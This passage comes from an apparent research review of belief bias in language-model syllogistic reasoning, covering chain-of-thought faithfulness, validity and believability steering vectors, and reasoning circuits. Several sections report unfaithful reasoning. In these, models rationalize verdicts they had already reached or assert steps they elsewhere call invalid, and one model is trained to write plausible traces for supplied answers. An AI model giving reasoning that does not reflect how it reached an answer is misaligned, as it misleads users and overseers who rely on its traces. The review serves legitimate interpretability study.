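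The contradictions could also arise because changing the wording changes which facts a model recalls, and the model then reasons faithfully from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this explanation, and in about half of the unfaithful pairs the only inconsistency was in the facts. But in a typical model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts for both questions and changed only the argument, which differences in recall can't explain. Ambiguous questions could also cause errors. The researchers estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, and an earlier version with weaker checks gave rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, so the very low rates are hard to interpret precisely.

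These percentages can't be carried over to syllogisms, because they are shares of question pairs, not of wrong answers, and the questions depend on recalled facts. The models were also justifying a lean towards answering "yes" or "no", which is closer to a rejection habit than to belief bias. A similar test for syllogisms could pair two arguments of the same form, one with a believable conclusion and one without. If a model accepted one by following the premises and rejected the other by citing a rule that applies equally to both, the rule would not be the real reason for the rejection.

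Newer work mostly confirms that unfaithful traces occur, but does not give a rate that applies here. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes details of a prompt to see which ones affect a model's choice, then compares the results with the model's explanation. It found unfaithful traces in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, and traces that omitted important parts of the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study of QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which found reasoning models substantially more faithful than standard ones. The earlier study tested only hints that invite the model to agree with the user.

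### Useful traces with bad steps

Someone who rejects the rationalization view can accept all of these examples and still hold that traces produce verdicts. A trace may help by restating the premises or keeping track of cases, even if other sentences in it are wrong and have no effect. A bad step would then not show that the verdict came first.

There is good evidence that many steps in written reasoning have little effect on the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes two 2023 studies in which researchers cut traces short or inserted errors, and the models' answers often stayed the same. The Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. It also describes work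 from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's accuracy on a formal reasoning task.

If the wording matters as little as these results suggest, a faulty sentence is weak evidence of rationalization. The results also weaken the near-removal view, which depends on the model carrying out the written procedure, because a correct sentence is then weak evidence that the model solved the problem that way.

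Models can also reach right answers through steps they would themselves call wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult undergraduate mathematics contest, and examined only the solutions with correct answers. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking had to find every exponent for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It tried a single example with the exponent 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out all larger exponents. Asked about that step in a separate conversation, the same model called it invalid. Standard models took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points more often than thinking models. A model that took a similar shortcut with a syllogism, trying one possible counterexample and then announcing that none exists, could accept an invalid argument.

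Bad reasoning is more likely to reach the correct answer when a problem has only two possible answers. Poesia and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on its own solutions to true/false logic problems. Training on every solution with a correct final answer brought no meaningful improvement, because many of them contained bad reasoning. Training on only the correct solutions that a theorem prover had certified raised accuracy on new problems to as much as 86%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final verdict can also reinforce bad reasoning.

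Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to current models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that earlier results from Apple, which seemed to show reasoning models failing on fairly simple problems, came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. His objection concerned accuracy, so it does not show that the written reasoning of newer models is more faithful. But every researcher in the Quanta essay agreed that findings from small open models may not hold for the newest commercial ones, and much of the evidence on syllogisms comes from such small models.

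### Tests for a syllogism

Four tests together could show, in most individual cases, whether the written reasoning produced the verdict or justified it. Qwen3-32B would be a good model to test because, in the experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues, it still rejected 11 valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions after reasoning.

If the model accepts a valid argument when it answers directly but rejects it after reasoning, the error probably arose during the writing. Qwen3-32B rejected only 9 of these valid arguments when it answered directly, so at least 2 of the 11 errors it made after reasoning were not in its direct answers. When both verdicts are wrong, the model may have rationalized its first answer, or it may have made the same logical mistake twice.

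Researchers can also examine the written reasoning by replacing the argument's categories with nonsense words. If the model rejects the real argument but accepts the nonsense version, comparing the two traces shows where they first diverge. For example, the model might copy "all blargs are zimons" correctly but turn "all reptiles are flowers" into "some reptiles are flowers". This test identifies the influence of belief but doesn't show whether it acted before or during the writing.

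Researchers could stop the model after a quarter or half of its trace and ask for a verdict. A verdict that is wrong from the start and never changes fits rationalization. They could also take a correct trace for a valid argument written with nonsense words, replace those words with the real categories, remove the final verdict and let the model finish. If it then answers "valid", it can follow a sound trace and the problem lies in writing one. If it answers "invalid", belief is strong enough to override a finished proof. Inserting errors into the trace gives results that are harder to interpret, because a model that notices and repairs an error gives the same answer as a model that ignores its trace.

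Researchers could test whether the reasoning produces the verdict by generating many traces for the same argument. If believability causes an error in one trace in ten at random, the model would usually be wrong about twice in 20 attempts, and 15 wrong verdicts would be practically impossible. A model that rationalizes a verdict it has already reached should be wrong nearly every time, perhaps with different reasons. Researchers could also keep the first few sentences of a trace and generate many different endings. If the share of wrong verdicts jumps after a particular sentence, that sentence probably helped to produce the verdict. Maraia and colleagues had each model always choose its most probable next word, which gives only one trace per argument, so their results can't show how verdicts vary across traces.

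The strongest evidence for rationalization would be an argument that the model judges correctly with nonsense words but incorrectly with real ones, both when it answers directly and in nearly every trace, even after researchers cut or replace the reasoning. The tests would still be worth checking on a model whose behavior is known, such as the one in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, which its developers trained to write plausible reasoning for an answer they had already supplied. Researchers could train a similar model on syllogisms, supplying the believable verdict each time, and train an ordinary model on the same traces. A test that can't distinguish these two models would not be informative about Qwen3-32B.

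## Whether believability still influences the model internally

A model can give the right verdict after reasoning in writing and still lean internally towards the believable verdict. Researchers have looked for this lean in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Most of the evidence comes from the same ten models whose bias fell by about three quarters when they reasoned step by step.

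### How a concept becomes a direction

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so subtracting one activation from another gives a vector with a direction and a length.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used this to find a direction for validity at each layer:

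1. They gave the model many syllogisms and recorded its activation at the last token before the verdict.
2. They averaged the activations that came before the answer "valid", and separately those that came before "invalid". They sorted by the model's own verdicts, right or wrong, because they wanted to know what the model takes to be valid.
3. They subtracted the "invalid" average from the "valid" average. The result is the validity vector.
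4. They tested the vector by adding it to the activations whenever the model had answered "invalid" and subtracting it whenever the model had answered "valid". The share of verdicts that changed is the vector's steering power.

The test is necessary because two averages nearly always differ somewhat, even if the model makes no use of the difference.

To build the believability vector, they asked the model whether each of the 1,056 different conclusions in their source data, standing alone, was true or false. They then subtracted the "false" average from the "true" average.

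Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the averages are (3, 1) before "valid" and (1, 1) before "invalid", the validity vector is (2, 0). If the averages are (2, 3) before "true" and (1, 1.5) before "false", the believability vector is (1, 1.5). An argument with the activation (1.2, 1) is close to the "invalid" average, and adding the validity vector moves it to (3.2, 1), close to the "valid" average.

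In the real models, both vectors had a steering power near 0 in early layers and near 1 in late layers. Steering along a single direction in the late layers could therefore reverse almost any verdict, whether the model answered directly or reasoned first.

### The two directions overlap

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine near 0, whereas the two vectors in the invented example have a cosine of 0.55.

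In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the validity and believability vectors was 0.48 to 0.64, averaged over the layers where steering worked well. This is an angle of 50 to 61 degrees, so the directions overlap a lot but are not identical. The other models showed the same pattern.

The overlap could be an artifact, since both tasks ask for one of two answers and use the same words. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore calculated vectors for two control tasks. In one, the model judged which of two categories was broader, using the same category words as the syllogisms. In the other, it judged whether a request was harmful or harmless. The cosine with the validity vector was 0.10 to 0.13 for one control vector and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

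The controls rule out shared vocabulary as the explanation, but they do not fully rule out shared approval, since calling a claim "valid" or "true" is a way of accepting it. In late layers, where the model is close to choosing its answer, the two vectors may share a general direction for accepting what the prompt proposes. The low control values count against this, because "harmless" is also a kind of approval, but approving a request is not the same as accepting a claim. A yes/no question about something unrelated to truth would be a better control.

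### Each direction can change the other verdict

Bertolazzi and colleagues then steered the validity task with the believability vector, and the believability task with the validity vector. In the invented example, adding the believability vector to (1.2, 1) gives (2.2, 2.5), which is closer to the "valid" average than to the "invalid" one. Steering also carried over between tasks in the real models. In nine of the ten, at least one layer had a steering power above 0.75 in both directions, while in Qwen3-4B it reached about 0.5. Qwen3-14B, which is less biased than Qwen2.5-32B when it answers directly, had fewer layers where steering carried over.

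So a push towards "true" can make a model call an invalid argument valid. This is stronger evidence than the cosine alone because it comes from an intervention. However, the researchers do not report steering the verdicts with the control vectors or random vectors, so it is unclear how many verdicts an unrelated push of the same size would change.

*Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Cho and Kweon, 2026) shows why such a test is needed. It used logical fallacies to look for a direction in the activations that represents validity. At the best layer, a probe could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones 82% of the time, but steering along the direction did not give control over validity. It lowered Qwen3-8B's preference for the valid option from 3.96 to 2.40, and a random vector of the same length lowered it to 2.13.

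Their labels were noisy, since another model accepted only 28% of a sample of the "valid" conclusions as strictly valid. The result is a reason to run the control, but it is not a refutation. A random vector is also unlikely to produce a steering power near 1, because it would have to turn "invalid" into "valid" when added and "valid" into "invalid" when subtracted.

### Overlap as a predictor of bias

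If the overlap causes belief bias, models with more overlap should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, covering ten models, direct and step-by-step answers, and three wordings of each prompt. They left out three combinations in which a small model ignored the request to reason. The fitted equation is

CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (if the model answers directly)

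plus a small adjustment for each model. At a similarity of 0.55, it gives a content effect (CE) of about 0.05 after step-by-step reasoning and 0.23 for direct answers, the same as the averages for the ten models.

The coefficient for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 1.01. A model with a similarity 0.1 higher would have a CE between 0.01 and 0.10 higher. How a model answers matters more than how much its two directions overlap. The effect of answering directly is estimated much more precisely (0.16 to 0.22) and is as large as the effect of raising similarity by 0.34, about twice the whole range between the two main models.

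The regression also assumes that overlap has the same effect on direct answers and on answers after reasoning, so it could produce a positive coefficient even if overlap predicted bias only in direct answers. Separate slopes for the two ways of answering would show whether overlap still predicts bias after reasoning, but the published regression does not include them.

### What written reasoning leaves unchanged

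Written reasoning lowered CE, but across the models, the similarity between the two directions was not significantly different for direct and step-by-step answers (p = 0.625). Steering worked about as well after reasoning as without it, both with a task's own vector and with the other task's vector.

A non-significant difference does not show that the similarity was equal. The test used only ten models and treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different models, so it would miss a small change. But a small change would explain little of the drop in CE. By the regression's estimate, similarity would have to fall by about 0.34 to account for that drop, and the test would probably have detected a fall that large.

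Bertolazzi and colleagues compressed the activations of Qwen2.5-32B to three dimensions and plotted them. When the model answered directly, many points lay near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", even in late layers. When it reasoned first, the points formed tighter groups further from the boundary.

### Override or dormancy

The results fit two explanations. One is that written reasoning overrides the bias. The believability of the conclusion still affects the verdict, but the reasoning trace affects it more. In the two-number example, the verdict is "valid" when the first number is above 2. Suppose an unbelievable conclusion lowers this number by 0.5. In a direct answer, a valid argument that would be at 2.2 drops to 1.7, and the model outputs "invalid". If written reasoning first moves the argument to 2.9, the same reduction leaves it at 2.4, and the verdict is correct.

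The other explanation is that the overlap remains but no longer has an effect. By the end of a trace that concludes "so the argument is valid", the model only has to repeat the verdict. The directions for "true" and "valid" are still similar, but the facts about reptiles and flowers no longer move the activation along either of them.

These explanations make different predictions, which nobody seems to have tested for syllogisms.

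| | Override | Dormancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence in correct verdicts after reasoning** | Lower when the conclusion conflicts with logic | The same whether or not it conflicts |
| **Removing the believability direction just before the verdict** | Corrects some of the remaining errors | Changes nothing |
| **Similarity and CE among models that reason** | More overlap goes with more remaining bias | No relation |
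| **Wrong verdicts after reasoning** | Sometimes contradict a sound trace | Follow from a faulty trace |

Steering can change the verdict after a written trace, but this doesn't settle whether believability still influences the model internally. The researchers recalculated the vectors for step-by-step answers, and vectors between more widely separated groups are longer. The steering results therefore show that a large artificial push can change the verdict, not that an ordinary unbelievable conclusion has any effect. The similarity of the vectors doesn't show this either, because the believability vector comes from judging single statements. It reflects how the model represents "true" when asked about truth, not how strongly it represents the conclusion's truth while judging an argument.

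Whether reasoning overrides the pull of believability or the pull is dormant matters most for harder problems. If reasoning only overrides the pull, the bias should return whenever the written reasoning is inconclusive. If the pull is dormant, errors on hard problems should come from mistakes in the written reasoning, although belief could still have caused those mistakes.

### Removing the believability direction

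Steering can also lower CE. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation in the believability task from the average in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the activations of models that answered directly. In Qwen2.5-32B, CE fell from 0.348 to 0.072, compared with 0.095 for step-by-step reasoning. They chose the layer that gave a good result, so the reduction from steering may be overstated.

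Steering barely changed accuracy, which rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, while written reasoning raised it to 94.6%. Steering mostly spread the model's errors more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions, whereas reasoning removed most of them. Written reasoning therefore does more than remove the influence of belief.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) steered activations with a vector pointing from belief-driven errors to correct answers. This roughly halved the bias of Llama 3.1 8B, but two of the eight models in their main test did not improve at any steering strength. Maraia and colleagues moved activations towards those that the same models produce when letters replace the categories, which raised the models' average bias-penalized accuracy from 58 to 97.

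Cho and Kweon also tried removing the believability direction on their own set of syllogisms. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 97.5% to 100%, and its gap between believable and unbelievable content disappeared. They stress that the gain came from this removal, not from adding a validity direction. But the test had 40 items, so the improvement is one syllogism. Llama-2 7B answered "no" to every item, and steering did not help.

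All of these experiments intervened on models without a long reasoning trace. Repeating the intervention on a model that has finished reasoning, just before it gives its verdict, would test the second row of the table.

### How belief enters a syllogism circuit

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that carry out the inference. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model with 345 million parameters. The model had to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, and the likely mistake is B, which followed "All A are" earlier in the text. The researchers measured how much more the model favored C than B.

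They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that move information between tokens. They changed the second B to a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then put back the original activations one component at a time to see which of them restored the preference for C. This revealed a sequence of steps:

1. Some early heads favor B because they repeat the first premise.
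2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises.
3. One head uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, and C wins.

Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction, which differs from the way a human expert would apply a rule of inference.

The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the output of chosen attention heads with its average, which removes whatever those heads contribute to a particular argument. For arguments written with letters, the circuit was necessary (performance fell without it) and sufficient (performance recovered fully with only the circuit working). The same was true for arguments with real words and true premises. For arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient.

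A second test changed only the subject, such as "pilots", which should not affect the choice between "blond" and "people". The change made no difference on average with letters (0.00), but with real words it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 0.66, although the effect varied widely between arguments (standard deviation 1.27).

Kim and colleagues conclude that heads that encode world knowledge contaminate a mechanism that doesn't otherwise depend on content. The experiment with the subject supports this, since it shows that the particular words matter. The failed sufficiency test is harder to interpret. If the heads outside the circuit only added bias, the model should have done better on false premises without them, but it did worse. Some of those heads seem to have helped it reach the right answer.

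The researchers found similar patterns in other models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and heads contributed in more complicated ways as models grew. Llama 3.2 1B correctly completed 100% of the arguments with letters, 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy was at least 60% on four of the 15 undisputed forms and ranged from 4% to 59% on the other 11. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four forms and one other. The study used only valid arguments, so it doesn't test whether models reject invalid ones.

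These models are smaller than the ten that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, and they wrote no reasoning. But the contrast between letters and words may explain why a trace helps. A model that rewrites the argument with A, B and C gives its inference mechanism the kind of input it handles best. The remainder view's objection still applies, since later attention heads can draw on the original words.

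### Where the overlap might come from

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models link validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text have true premises. Two findings are consistent with an origin in pretraining, though neither concerns the overlap between validity and truth. Kim and colleagues found almost the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium before and after further training on argumentative texts. The 2025 study of 32 cognitive biases concluded that these biases come mainly from pretraining.

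Everyday use of the word "valid" could also produce the overlap. People usually call a point "valid" when they think it is true or reasonable, so a model could learn to associate "valid" with "true" without reading any formal arguments. If the conjecture about arguments is right, more examples of valid arguments with false premises would reduce the overlap. If everyday usage is the cause, the overlap should shrink when the prompt avoids the word "valid" and asks whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

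### Following the two concepts through a trace

Bertolazzi and colleagues took all their measurements at the last token before the verdict. Belief could have influenced an earlier step, such as the restatement of a premise, and left no sign at the end except a confident wrong answer. A search found no study that tracked both validity and believability through the whole reasoning trace, though several recent papers are relevant to how this could be done.

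The directions may change with context. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares activations for statements with and without added context, and reports that context changes both the direction and the length of the vector separating true from false. A reasoning trace adds a lot of context. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions also depend on the layer, the task and the instructions in the prompt. They could perform no better than chance when judging a statement required the model to count more than two items. A believability vector taken from single statements might therefore fail to detect believability in the middle of a proof.

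Logic may also show up in how activations change from step to step instead of in their positions. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) proposes that logical form governs these changes, so arguments with the same form but different topics should follow paths of similar shape. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) objects that this analysis is "largely theoretical" and focuses on idealized logical structures. If the proposal is right, a vector measured at a single token would miss much of how the model handles logic.

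Boppana and colleagues showed that a reasoning model's answer can be tracked, but that the choice of method matters. On general knowledge questions, when their probe disagreed with the answer DeepSeek-R1 gave when interrupted, the interrupted answer was more often right early in the trace, whereas in GPT-OSS the probe was.

For syllogisms, researchers could recalculate both vectors at several points in the trace. At each point, they could compare arguments of the same form with believable and unbelievable conclusions, and measure how far apart the two groups lie along the believability direction. If the groups merge as the trace goes on, the overlap has become dormant. If they stay apart while both move away from the boundary between the verdicts, the reasoning is overriding a bias that is still active. Researchers could then remove the believability direction at each point, removing a random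 vector as a control, to find where in the trace belief changes the verdict.
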